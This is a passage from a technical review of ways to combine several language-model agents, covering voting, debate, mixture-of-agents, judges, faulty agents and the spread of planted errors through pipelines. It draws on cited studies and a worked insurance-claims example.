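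If C had also missed the change in the policy, all three agents would have refused the strike claims and no disagreement would have triggered a review. Only a random check of unanimous decisions can catch such errors. If 5% of unanimous decisions are wrong, a reviewer who checks 60 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

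## Experiments on discussion and synthesis as alternatives to voting

A vote doesn't use the agents' reasons. When agents disagree on a claim, the reviewer who settles it reads those reasons, and a language model can too. The insurer could let its three checking agents read one another's answers and revise their own, have another model write one decision from all three answers, or have a judge inspect the reasoning and choose an answer. None of these methods sets explicit weights, so an agent's influence may have little to do with its accuracy.

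### Agents that revise after reading one another

In a multi-agent debate, each agent first answers alone, then in each later round reads other agents' latest responses and answers again. A vote on the last round's answers usually decides the result. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the benefit of discussion from the benefit of having several answers by also taking a vote before any discussion. They used five copies of a small model on seven benchmarks ranging from arithmetic to medicine. In one design every agent read all the others' answers, in another each agent read only some of them, and in a third a central agent merged the answers.

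The table gives average accuracy in per cent with two rounds of debate. It also gives averages that exclude the arithmetic benchmark, which had a large effect on the overall averages.

| Rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Without arithmetic | Llama-3.1-8B | Without arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0 | 70.5 | 62.0 | 60.2 |
| Vote, no debate | 76.9 | 73.2 | 72.4 | 69.7 |
| Debate, all read all | 73.8 | 73.4 | 69.3 | 67.2 |
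| Debate, each reads some | 73.3 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 67.4 |
| Debate, central agent | 65.5 | 69.3 | 60.9 | 58.9 |

Voting beat debate by a clear margin with Llama. With Qwen, its lead over the best debate came entirely from arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and debate 76%. More rounds of debate didn't help, and after five rounds the design in which all agents read each other's output had fallen to 70.5% with Qwen and 67.6% with Llama.

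The comparison favoured debate, which used more compute. A vote of five takes five calls to the model, while two rounds of debate among five agents take fifteen, with longer inputs. With equal compute, the vote would have about fifteen answers, and its lead would widen if the extra answers helped at all.

Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model in which an agent's belief is a set of counts. Suppose each agent starts with three counts for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so it answers correctly with probability 0.6. It then reads five answers, including its own, and adds one count for each. On average three of the five are right, so the expected belief is (3 + 3)/10, which is still 0.6. A round in which all five are right raises the belief to 0.8, and a round in which none are right lowers it to 0.3. The belief is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals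 its present value.

Debate can make the final vote slightly worse in this model. With these numbers, a vote of the five agents is right 68.3% of the time before the debate and 66.7% after one round. Each agent is as accurate as before, but all five have read the same answers and now tend to be wrong at the same time.

The model assumes that right and wrong answers are equally persuasive. Debate would help if good arguments persuaded agents more often than bad ones did. Choi and colleagues found that the agents' average accuracy stayed nearly flat over the rounds, which suggests that good and bad arguments persuaded agents about equally often. The arithmetic results with Qwen fit this assumption less well. After three rounds in which all agents read each other's answers, the vote scored 67%, below the 81% that one agent scored alone, so wrong answers may have been more persuasive there.

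Debate would easily beat the vote if agents could keep their answers whenever they were right, but that requires knowing the right answer. Choi and colleagues tried two practical substitutes. In one, an agent keeps its answer if it matches the previous round's majority. In the other, it adopts the majority's answer with probability 0.3. Both raised Qwen's two-round average to about 76%, just short of the plain vote.

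When the agents had different roles, debate beat voting in one result. On medical questions, a team with roles such as doctor and psychologist scored 84.2% after debate and 82.4% by voting, a difference of about five questions. On school mathematics, a team with different roles scored 93.7% by voting and at most 89.0% after debate.

Debate has no fitted weights that could become outdated, but its effect could still change with the inputs because an agent that knows less about a subject may be easier to mislead. Choi and colleagues did not compare familiar and unfamiliar inputs in these experiments.

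### Following the majority without being told to

Agents in a debate may also respond to how many others hold an answer, regardless of the arguments for it. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) isolated this effect in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, a version of which appeared in *Science Advances* in 2026. Their agents chose between two options, with no right answer and no reason to prefer either. Each agent started with one option at random, and at every step one randomly chosen agent saw all the others' current choices and chose again. According to *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026), the prompts never told the agents to follow the majority or to agree.

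Most of the ten models did follow it. If m is the share of agents choosing the first option minus the share choosing the second, the probability that an agent chose the first option was close to

P(m) = ½ (1 + tanh(βm)).

De Marzo and colleagues call β the majority force. Suppose 30 of 50 agents favour the first option, so m is 0.2. At β = 1, an agent chooses that option about 60% of the time, which reproduces the existing split. At β = 3, it does so about 77% of the time, so the majority tends to grow. For the whole group to agree in a reasonable time, β has to exceed about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

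For most models, β fell as the group grew, which limits how many agents can reach agreement. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. The more capable models generally followed the majority more strongly. These models are old, so the figures may not describe current ones.

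Neither option was correct, so the experiment cannot show that agents would give up a right answer to join a wrong majority. The agents also had no arguments to read. Öz quotes De Marzo's caution that the results show "a basic ingredient is in place", not that agents can work together on complex tasks. The University of Konstanz's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* describes a follow-up study in which groups of agents agreed completely on wrong decisions.

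A tendency to adopt the majority answer would harm the insurer most when the claims change. In the earlier example, agents A and B apply the old policy wording to strike claims and C applies the new wording. If C switches to their answer during the discussion, the system loses both the right answer and the disagreement that would have sent the claim to a reviewer. An insurer that uses debate should therefore record the agents' first answers and base escalation on those.

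### One answer written from many

Mixture-of-Agents (MoA) arranges models in layers instead of having them discuss the question. Several models answer the question, the models in the next layer each read all those answers and write an improved one, and a final model, the aggregator, writes the reply. The aggregator alone determines how much of each answer to use.

*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) reports that a mixture of open models outscored GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a language model judges which of two responses to an instruction is better. With GPT-4o as the aggregator, the mixture won 78.7% of comparisons, against 59.8% with an open model. Correcting for response length changed these figures to 65.7% and 65.1%, so length accounted for almost all of the difference. A judge that chooses among an insurer's agents could also favour longer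 answers.

An aggregator can write a better answer from other models' answers than it would alone. In *Balancing Act*, Abdulaal, Jin and colleagues (2025) built a two-layer mixture of six open models with Qwen1.5-72B as the aggregator. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Qwen1.5-72B alone scored 34.1%, the best member, Llama-3-70B, scored 50.4%, and the mixture scored 55.2%. On the easier GSM8K problems, the mixture led Llama-3-70B by only 0.9 points. These comparisons don't show whether synthesis improved on voting, because they don't include a vote on the same six answers. The mixture also used several times as much computation as a single model.

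Part of the gain may come from having several answers, regardless of which models wrote them. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) compared mixtures of different models with Self-MoA, in which one strong model writes all the answers and an aggregator combines them. Self-MoA did better on many popular benchmarks, particularly when the models in the mixture varied in quality. A weak model adds variety, but it also adds bad answers that the aggregator has to filter out.

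This advantage depends on knowing which model is strongest, and old test data may identify the wrong one if the inputs change. A mixed team gives some protection against one model failing, but only if the aggregator detects the failure.

Abdulaal and colleagues also tested whether to remove unusual answers before the aggregator reads them. Their method turns each answer into an embedding, measures how widely the embeddings spread, and calculates how much the spread would shrink without each answer. It then drops the two answers that contribute most to the spread. The effect differed between tasks:

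| Benchmark | All answers | Two most unusual removed |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (instructions) | 59.5 | 58.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 93.9 | 94.2 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 55.2 | 56.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 84.3 | 85.2 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 94.3 | 93.8 |

The differences are small, and some could be due to chance, but the pattern makes sense. A mathematics problem has one right answer, so an unusual response is often a mistake, whereas an instruction such as "write a short story" has many good responses. Filtering out unusual responses is risky when the inputs change, because the one agent that has understood the change will look unusual. On the strike claims, the filter would tend to discard C.

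Abdulaal and colleagues also choose the members of the mixture for each query, based on the skills the query seems to need. This is a form of routing, so it could fail on new kinds of task, as other routers do. None of the MoA results given here compare performance on familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

### A judge that reads the reasoning

A judge selects one of the existing answers, so its accuracy cannot exceed the oracle accuracy. The simplest judge reads every agent's full reasoning and picks the best answer. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentAuditor, in which the judge compares only the points where the agents diverge.

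The method splits each agent's reasoning into steps and turns each step into an embedding. It then builds a tree, merging steps that are similar enough and starting a new branch where they differ. At each fork, the judge sees the shared steps before it and the next few steps on each branch. The judge checks these steps for errors of fact, logic and arithmetic, then picks a branch to follow. Agents that repeat the same reasoning form a single branch, which reduces the effect of repetition but doesn't remove it, because the judge's prompt still includes the number of agents on each branch.

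To stop the judge from simply choosing the popular branch, Yang and colleagues trained it on pairs of branches, one leading to the right answer and one to a wrong answer. The right branch had more support in some pairs and less in others. They also varied the order of the branches.

AgentAuditor was tested with small Llama and Qwen models in four existing multi-agent systems, where it replaced only the final step. It averaged 59.5% across these systems and four benchmarks. An equal-weight vote averaged 56.3%, and a plain judge, a model asked to pick the best answer, did no better at 55.8%.

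Another experiment gave every rule the same three answers to each question. The questions came from MuSiQue, which requires combining several facts, and TriviaQA, which tests general knowledge. The oracle accuracy in the table was calculated from the share of the vote's errors where no agent was right.

| Rule | MuSiQue | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight vote | 29.8 | 59.9 |
| Plain judge | 30.5 | 58.5 |
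| AgentAuditor, untrained | 32.3 | 60.9 |
| AgentAuditor, trained | 34.2 | 63.4 |
| Oracle accuracy | 41.7 | 69.4 |

On both datasets, the trained version closed about 37% of the gap between the vote's accuracy and the oracle's. No judge could have corrected most of the vote's errors (83% on MuSiQue and 76% on TriviaQA), because no agent had given the right answer.

The plain judge did worse mainly because it was worse at choosing which votes to overrule. On the TriviaQA questions where the agents disagreed, it overruled the vote 46% of the time, and its replacement was right in 30% of those cases. The overall scores imply that the vote had been right in about 35% of them, so overruling it lowered accuracy. AgentAuditor overruled the vote 26% of the time and was right in 39% of those cases, while the vote had been right in only about 12%.

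Branch order still had some influence. When Yang and colleagues shuffled the branches, accuracy changed by less than a point, but the method's decision changed on 12% of MuSiQue questions and 6% of TriviaQA questions. An insurer could run the judge twice with the branches in different orders and send a claim to a reviewer if the decisions differ.

AgentAuditor used 973 tokens per question, compared with 1,762 for the plain judge. A vote needs no tokens beyond the agents' answers, so the comparison with voting is not quite at equal token use. The insurer could use the same number of tokens to run another agent or two, though this would help little if the agents make the same errors.

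### When the judge meets the same shift

Yang and colleagues trained the judge on the benchmarks' own training questions and tested it on other questions from the same benchmarks. The exception was AMC, a mathematics competition, for which they trained it on similar problems from other sets. On AMC, AgentAuditor scored 3.9 to 5.7 points higher than the vote. The scores are consistent with a test of only 83 problems, so the gain would be three to five problems. Competition problems from another source are also only a mild change of input.

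The untrained version's results are slightly more reassuring because it had not been fitted to the benchmarks. It beat the vote by 2.5 points on MuSiQue and 1.1 on TriviaQA. Training added another 1.9 points on MuSiQue and 2.4 on TriviaQA, but these are the gains most likely to disappear when the inputs change.

A judge is also a language model with gaps in its knowledge. In most of these experiments, it came from the same model family as the agents, so it probably shared many of their gaps. Goel and colleagues found that judges tend to accept wrong answers that they would have given themselves. On the strike claims, a judge that knows only the old policy wording would find A's and B's reasoning sound and C's mistaken, but one given the new wording could see that C was right. A judge's skill at finding arithmetic errors may carry over to a new subject better than its skill at checking facts,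 because checking a sum requires little outside knowledge.

Relying on a judge also means that one model decides every disputed case. Suppose the insurer's three agents are independent and each has accuracy 0.7. They disagree on 63% of claims, and the majority is right on 70% of those, so the vote's overall accuracy is 78.4%. A judge that picks the right side 80% of the time raises this to 84.7%. If the judge's rate drops to 55% on new claims while the agents' accuracy stays the same, overall accuracy falls to 69.0%, lower than one agent alone. The insurer could measure this risk as it would for a router, by leaving one kind of claim out of the judge's training and then testing the judge on it.

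### One faulty agent

One agent's reliability can also change while the inputs stay the same. A provider may update its model badly, a tool may stop working, or an outsider may gain control of it. With seven independent agents of accuracy 0.8, an equal-weight vote on yes-or-no questions is right 96.7% of the time. If one agent starts to give only wrong answers, the vote's accuracy falls to 90.1%. In a debate the damage may be greater, because the faulty agent can also change the others' answers.

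In computer science, a component with a Byzantine fault may behave in any way, including dishonestly. Classical methods for reaching agreement tolerate such faults in fewer than a third of the components. In their AAAI paper *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent Systems*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied networks of seven language-model agents in which six were "faulty".

In a first experiment, the agents exchanged answers with their neighbours without confidence weights. An agent's position in the network could matter a lot. In a star network, where every agent communicates only with the one at the centre, the group was right on nine of ten safety questions when the sound agent was at the centre and on one of ten when a faulty agent was. On mathematics questions, the two results were much closer, at nine of ten and eight of ten.

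Zheng and colleagues then added weights based on confidence. Each agent adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident, and the system then picks the answer with the highest average confidence among its supporters. The number of supporters only breaks ties. In one example, six agents answer 18 with a confidence of 0.005 each, and one answers 6 with 0.656, so the system chooses 6.

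The researchers measured confidence both by asking the agents to state it and by training a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from a model's hidden states whether its answer is right. With the probe, the group chose the right answer on all ten questions in every network, for both mathematics and safety. With stated confidence, it was right on nine or ten of the mathematics questions but only two to four of the safety questions.

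These perfect scores depend on favourable conditions. The faulty agents were weaker models that made ordinary mistakes and were not deceptive. Zheng and colleagues chose the ten questions for each task to separate strong models from weak ones. Initial accuracy in the probe tests was exactly one in seven, which fits a sound agent that was always right and six others that were always wrong. The probe also needs labelled answers for training and access to each model's internals, which many commercial services do not provide.

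The main experiments did not test a probe on a kind of question absent from its training. Like any fitted rule, the probe could lose accuracy on new inputs, and its errors would matter more than errors in a vote. Suppose six agents give the right answer with an average confidence of 0.90, and one faulty agent gives a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.95. An equal-weight vote picks the right answer by six to one, but the confidence rule picks the wrong one. The confidence rule works well when one good agent faces six bad ones and the probe can tell them apart, but a vote is usually safer when only one of several agents is faulty.

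## Experiments that plant errors in multi-stage pipelines

Voting, discussion and judging all happen at one stage but usually use material from an earlier one. Suppose a customer of the insurer paid £310 for a hotel room and the extraction agent writes £370. All three checking agents then read £370. To study such cases, researchers plant a known error at one stage, let the rest of the pipeline run, and record whether each later stage repeats, enlarges or corrects it. Because they know what they changed, they can follow the error even when later agents reword the text around it.

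An error at an early stage can make all the checking agents fail together. If the extraction agent gets a decisive fact wrong on 5% of claims and every checker accepts what it reads, a vote among the checkers can hardly exceed 95% accuracy, however many there are. Like a new extraction model, the error also changes what the checkers read, which can make the old weights on their votes unsuitable.

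In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave agents HotpotQA questions and put a factual error either in the input that all the agents shared or in the input of a single agent. Averaged over six arrangements of agents, including voting, debate and a hierarchy, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when the error was in the shared input. It fell by about 2 to 4 points when only one agent received the error. A shared error reaches more agents, so a larger fall is to be expected, but a faulty early stage also passes its error to all the agents that follow. An insurer that tested its vote by corrupting one checker at a time would badly underestimate the harm that an error in its extraction stage could cause.

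### Errors that spread and errors that do not

Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *OrchestraBench*, tested which kinds of error spread. In 750 runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked through chains of sums with three to seven stages, each of which needed an earlier result. The researchers altered the prompt to plant one of five kinds of fault near the start: a failed tool, an ambiguous instruction, false information in the context, conflicting results from different agents, or a premature action.

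The table gives the average number of later stages that the fault corrupted, leaving out the failed tool.

| Stages in the chain | Later stages corrupted | Most possible | Share corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.93 | 1 | 93% |
| 4 | 1.85 | 2 | 93% |
| 5 | 2.80 | 3 | 93% |
| 6 | 3.63 | 4 | 91% |
| 7 | 4.67 | 5 | 93% |

In longer chains, the number of corrupted stages grew fivefold, but the share of stages corrupted barely changed. The added length gave each error more places to appear without making it more likely to spread. The final answer depends on whether any stage stops the error. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the growth is partly built into the design, because each sum uses the result of an earlier one.

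The failed tool never corrupted a later stage in these chains, because Claude did the sum without the tool. The final answer was still right in 30% of runs after an ambiguous instruction in a separate experiment, but it was never right after any of the other three faults. A likely reason is that a tool failure is visible, whereas a false number looks like any other number. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed nearly the same pattern, although Opus recovered from conflicting results in 10% of runs.

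The failed tool was harmless in one setting, but when the researchers presented the same sums as a loan application, with roles such as risk analyst and compliance officer, the share of correct final answers after a tool failure fell from 100% to 70%. A pipeline's ability to stop an error can therefore change with the wording of the task, as an agent's accuracy can.

Retrying did not help with the false information, the conflicting results or the premature action, because the fault was still there on the second attempt. When the model had permission to correct errors, it recovered in 67% of runs if it also received a correct value from an earlier stage. Without that value, it seldom found the error and recovered in only 8% of runs.

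The same model handled every stage in these runs, so the experiment cannot show whether a different model at a later stage would have caught more errors.

### How an error becomes harder to find

An error can change form as it moves through a pipeline that writes text, whereas in a chain of sums it remains a wrong number. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, built a pipeline of four agents for financial analysis. A researcher extracts figures from company filings, an analyst calculates growth rates and ratios, a writer turns these into a report of 300 to 500 words, and a reviewer checks whether the report is consistent. Each agent sees only the text from the agent before it.

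Singh and Pawar planted 346 wrong figures in the researcher's output for 140 questions, changing amounts by 15–40% and percentages by 3–12 points. In their illustration, the researcher gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The analyst calculates a growth rate from the wrong figure, and the writer attributes the rise to supply disruptions. The reviewer has no filing to check the report against, so it approves the report, which is consistent but wrong.

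The researchers then tried to detect the errors at each stage in two ways. GPT-4o looked for suspicious claims without seeing the correct figures, and a simple program compared the numbers in the text with the correct ones. The table gives the percentage of planted errors that each method detected.

| Output of | GPT-4o | Number matching |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0 | 91.9 |
| Analyst | 60.4 | 73.1 |
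| Writer | 53.2 | 65.0 |
| Reviewer | 50.9 | 67.1 |

Singh and Pawar interpret the fall as errors becoming hidden, but some errors probably disappeared instead. In a second pipeline without checks, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash, 96.8% of the wrong figures appeared in the researcher's output, 92.2% in the analyst's, 65.9% in the writer's and 60.7% in the final report. A short report leaves out many figures, and a detector can't find a wrong figure that has been left out. Leaving it out doesn't always remove the harm, though, because a growth rate calculated from it may remain.

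A stronger model detects more errors but still misses some. On the researcher's output, where detection is easiest, Llama 3 70B found 51.4% of the errors and Qwen3.5-397B found 87.0%. Both found wrong percentages more often than wrong dollar amounts, perhaps because a wrong amount can still be plausible. The insurer has the same difficulty with the hotel bill, because £370 is a plausible amount and only a check against the receipt will reveal the error.

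### Where to put the checks

Singh and Pawar next compared three versions of the Gemini pipeline: one with no checks, one with a check after the last agent, and one with a check after each of the first three agents. The checks matched numbers against the right figures, and the checks between stages also passed corrections to the next agent. The final report contained 60.7% of the errors without checks, 58.4% with the check at the end, and 16.2% with the checks between stages.

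The end check could do little to improve the results in this comparison because no agent came after it to correct the errors it found. The experiment shows the value of checking while a correction is still possible, but it doesn't show that late checks are useless. In the insurer's pipeline, a final check could still be useful if it held doubtful claims for a person to review.

To decide where checks are worth most, Singh and Pawar describe an error as moving through four states: a raw fact, a derived figure, a narrative, and an invisible error in an approved conclusion. At each of the three handoffs, a check either catches the error or lets it escape to the next state. The model is a Markov chain, which means that the chance of escape depends only on the error's present state and not on how it got there. They estimate the chances of escape as 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%. The chance of escaping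 all three checks is then

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 0.106,

or about 37 of the 346 errors. In fact, 80 errors (23.1%) passed all three checks, more than twice as many. (The share that remained in the final report was lower, at 16.2%, presumably because later agents left some of the wrong figures out.)

The model fails because the checks miss the same errors. The first check caught 261 errors and missed 85. The second would have caught about 44 of those 85 if its chance of catching an error were independent of the first's, but the second and third together caught only five. All three match numbers in the same way, so a number in a format that one check can't handle can get past all of them. Three checks of one kind are like three copies of one agent, so multiplying their error rates makes a pipeline look safer than it is.

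The 89.3% appears to be a share of all 346 errors, including those that had already disappeared before the third check. Only 24.6% of the wrong figures were still in the writer's text when it reached that check, so the check could not have caught more than that. It caught 10.7%, more than two fifths of those that were left. Late errors may therefore be easier to catch than the model suggests.

Singh and Pawar recommend focusing effort on checking the first handoff, where the check caught nearly all the errors that any check caught. This is sensible, because a raw figure is the easiest thing to compare with a source. But catching an error did not always remove it. After the first check, 70.2% of the wrong figures still appeared in the analyst's output, compared with 92.2% without checks. After the second, 24.6% appeared in the writer's text, compared with 65.9% without checks. The benefit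 of checking grew from 22 percentage points to 41, perhaps because the second check repeated corrections that the analyst had not followed. Testing the pipeline with only the first check would show how much the second added.

In 87 of the 266 cases in which a check caught an error, the wrong figure was also removed from the report without being replaced by the right one. An insurer could avoid this by having ordinary software, rather than the next agent, copy the amount from the receipt into the claim record. The planted errors were also fairly large. The checks ignore differences of up to 2%, so they would accept a hotel bill recorded as £316 instead of £310.

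### Predicting how far an error will spread

Planting an error at every stage of every pipeline would take a lot of computation. Yu and colleagues propose REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents), a method that measures how each agent responds to errors and calculates the effect on the whole system.

REPA runs the same question twice, once normally and once with a planted error. A separate model compares the two runs and scores how much each agent's input and output changed, from 0 to 1, for each of four types of error, such as factual errors and irrelevance. REPA then fits two sets of numbers for each agent. The first describes how changes in the source and in earlier agents' outputs combine to change the agent's input, and the second how a change in its input changes its output.

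The calculation is simple when there is only one type of error. Suppose a planted error changes the extraction agent's input by 0.4, and the agent passes on 0.9 of any change, so its output changes by 0.36. Each of the three checkers passes on half of that, or 0.18. If the decision agent's input adds up the checkers' changes with a weight of 0.3 each, it changes by 3 × 0.3 × 0.18 = 0.162. If the decision agent passes on 0.8 of this, the final output changes by about 0.13. The full method does the same calculation with matrices, which allow one type of error to turn into another.

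Yu and colleagues compared the predicted and measured effects on new questions. The rank correlation averaged 0.84 over three Qwen models, where 1 means the predicted order of the effects was exactly right and about 0 means it was no better than chance. A direct regression from the planted error to the final output, which ignored the agents in between, averaged 0.47. Knowing how the agents are connected therefore helped a good deal to predict which conditions would be worst.

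REPA predicted the size of the effects less well. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for the direct regression. It also predicts a change in content, which may or may not make the final answer wrong. The researchers checked their scoring model against GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, but they state that this check does not validate the older scores used for the prediction results.

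REPA may be more useful for deciding which agent to repair. An agent's output can be bad because the agent is faulty or because it received bad input, so REPA subtracts the decline inherited from earlier agents. When the researchers disabled one agent's function, REPA found the faulty agent 77% of the time, compared with 43% for choosing the agent with the largest change. In a related test, disabling agents cut accuracy from 32% to about 17%, and restoring the prompt of the one agent REPA selected raised it to about 31%.

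Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model a system in which agents read one another's messages over several rounds. Let s_i be the probability that agent i has adopted a particular false claim. In the next round it becomes

(1 − δ) s_i + (1 − s_i) × (1 − the product of (1 − β s_j) over all agents j that i reads).

Here β is the chance that one agent's message passes on the claim, and δ is the chance that an agent drops it. The best fit for a decentralised network was a β of 0.37. An agent that reads one message with the claim has a 37% chance of adopting it, but an agent that reads three has a chance of 1 − 0.63³ = 75%. The three messages may all repeat one original mistake, so repetition makes the claim more persuasive without adding evidence.

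Across four arrangements of agents, the fitted δ was between 0 and 0.025, so agents almost never dropped the claim once they had adopted it. By the end, 82% to 100% of the agents held it. Xie and colleagues fitted the formula to the same runs it describes, so its close fit doesn't show that it could predict the spread in a new system.

### When later stages reduce errors

Errors do not always persist. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, had two or three models answer in turn on topics such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each model read the original question and all the earlier answers before writing its own. The researchers planted no errors in these 500 runs. They scored the unsupported content in each answer from 0 to 1, and the average score fell from 0.422 to 0.272 in chains of three.

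Part of this fall is due to the choice of models. Each model's average matches the average for one position, which suggests that GPT-5.3 always answered first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama-3-70B last. Llama may simply make fewer unsupported claims. In a separate comparison of different orders, GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 when it answered first and 0.33 to 0.34 when it answered last. Reading earlier answers therefore seems to help, but by less than the full fall.

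The later models also removed some correct content. From one answer to the next, they corrected 35% of the claims that Jamshidi and colleagues tracked and weakened another 19%, but they deleted 11% and spoiled 4% that had been right. Factual accuracy fell from 78.9% to 76.9%. An insurer that judged its pipeline only by the number of false statements might not notice that it had deleted a fact that made an insurance claim valid.

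In Barrak (2025), *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, later stages also repaired more answers than they harmed. A planner proposed an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor solved the question after seeing that answer, and a critic reviewed the result. Claude Sonnet 4 repaired 10.0% and harmed 0.25% as executor, and repaired 3.0% and harmed 1.9% as critic. The paper does not give the denominators for these percentages, so they cannot be converted into a gain in accuracy.

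A chain can also unintentionally give one agent nearly all the weight. In a simple version of Barrak's pipeline, two Gemini 2.5 Pro agents followed by GPT-4o scored 71.7% on programming questions. Gemini alone scored 99.2% and GPT-4o alone 69.3%, so the last agent seems to have replaced many right answers with its own. With defined roles and structured handoffs, the same three agents scored 98.4%. The new prompts may explain much of this gain, since Claude scored 53.5% alone on these questions but was wrong 3.9% of the time as planner.

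Singh and Pawar's results may differ from those of Jamshidi and colleagues because the later agents had different information. In the financial pipeline, the later agents did not have the filing and probably did not know its figures. In the photosynthesis chains, they had the original question and could draw on their training. This explanation also fits the arithmetic chains, where recovery depended on a trusted value. But the studies differ in many other ways, so a direct test would have to vary only the later agents' access to the source. The insurer could run such a test by giving its checkers the summary for every test claim and the receipts for only half of them.

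### Errors in use and weights fitted on clean input

Planting an error shows what happens after it occurs, but not how often such errors occur naturally. Suppose one kind of error reaches the final decision 90% of the time but occurs on one claim in a thousand, while another reaches it only 20% of the time but occurs on 3% of claims. The second causes more than six times as many wrong decisions, although it looks less dangerous in an experiment. Natural error rates can vary more than they do in this example. In Barrak's pipeline, the planner was wrong on 0.8% of programming questions with Gemini and on 40% of exam questions with GPT-4o.

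Records of real failures show which errors are worth planting. According to Chen and colleagues, a 2025 study by Cemri and colleagues examined more than 1,600 recorded runs of seven multi-agent frameworks and sorted the failures into 14 types. Chen and colleagues took their five faults from this list, so the faults resemble ones that occur in practice. But they planted each fault equally often, whereas faults in a working system would occur at different rates. An insurer would have to estimate its own rates, for example by comparing a random sample of extracted amounts with the receipts.

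Wrong summaries can make fitted weights less accurate than an equal-weight vote. Suppose again that the three checkers are independent and have accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7 on correct summaries, so the fitted weights let the strongest one decide alone. It may be strongest because it follows the summary closely, while the other two check the receipts. If a wrong summary always misleads the strongest checker and leaves the others at 0.7, the fitted weights give the wrong decision on every claim with a wrong summary. An equal-weight vote is right on 49% of those claims, which is how often both of the other checkers are right. On correct summaries, the fitted weights are only 3.2 percentage points more accurate, so the equal-weight vote is better overall once more than about 6% of summaries are wrong.

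The result reverses if the strong checker is the one that reads the receipts. A wrong summary then misleads the two weaker checkers, which outvote the strong one every time in a majority vote, but the fitted weights still give the right decision on 90% of these claims. The checkers' accuracies on correct summaries are the same in both cases, so they cannot be used to predict which weights would still work when a summary is wrong.

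The experiments with planted errors did not involve fitted voting weights, so this question remains open. Jamshidi and colleagues define a rule that favours models with a good record on validation data, but they report results only for models that answer in turn. In a fairly simple experiment, a developer could fit the weights on correct summaries, plant errors in some of the summaries for a second set of claims, and compare the old weights with equal weights and with weights refitted on the corrupted set. The planted errors should include the kinds that the extraction agent makes, because a checker that notices an absurd amount may still accept a plausible but wrong one.

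## A reliability assessment of one real pipeline

A developer needs to know how errors spread and how often the whole system will fail in use. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) estimates that failure rate for a pipeline that looks up the official hazards of chemicals. One agent finds a substance's page on the website of the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), a second turns the page into images, and a third reads the images and returns the hazard statements, which are standard codes for dangers such as flammability. An answer is correct only if it contains exactly the codes that ECHA lists.

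The researchers tested whether the reading stage would be more reliable if three models read each page and voted. They used GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The vote kept every code that most of the models reported. The test covered nine substances, including acetone, nicotine and paracetamol, and each model read each substance's pages ten times. The models read saved copies of the right pages, so the test covers only the last of the three stages. In actual use, all three models would fail together if the first agent found the wrong page.

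### Operational profiles

A system's failure rate depends on its operational profile, which is how likely it is to receive each kind of input in use. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's reliability as the probability that it completes a given number of future tasks without failure under a given profile. A benchmark score reflects this reliability only if the benchmark has the same mix of inputs as the profile.

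Tunctürk and colleagues applied this approach to the vote. They divided the substances into those with one hazard statement (two of the nine) and those with several (the other seven), and assumed that in use 20% of substances would have one statement. The overall failure rate is then

0.2 × (failure rate with one statement) + 0.8 × (failure rate with several).

A developer with a log of past inputs can estimate the profile instead of assuming it, but the estimate is uncertain if the log is short. If m of M logged inputs are of one kind, the method puts that kind's share between m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s), where a larger s gives a wider, more cautious range. With s = 2, 2 medical claims among 10 inputs give a share of 17% to 33%, and 200 among 1,000 give 20.0% to 20.2%.

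### Intervals in place of single numbers

GPT-5-mini made no errors in 90 runs, but it could still make one. A Bayesian estimate combines the test results with a prior, an assumption about the failure rate made before the test. In simple cases the prior works like a few imaginary test results. Suppose an agent fails 3 of 10 tests and the prior counts as two more tests. The estimated failure rate is 3/12, or 25%, if the agent passes both imaginary tests, and 5/12, or 42%, if it fails both. An assessor with no good reason to prefer one prior can report the whole interval, here 25% to 42%.

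Tunctürk and colleagues used a more elaborate set of 32 priors, which also lets an agent's results on one kind of substance affect its estimate for the other. The interval shows only how much the estimate depends on the prior. It is not a confidence interval because it does not account for chance in which inputs were tested.

| | Failures, one statement | Failures, several | Interval, one statement | Interval, several | Overall interval |
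|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 20 | 0 of 70 | 0.0011–0.0764 | 0.0003–0.0260 | 0.0005–0.0361 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0 of 18 | 7 of 69 | 0.0023–0.1150 | 0.1021–0.1291 | 0.0822–0.1263 |
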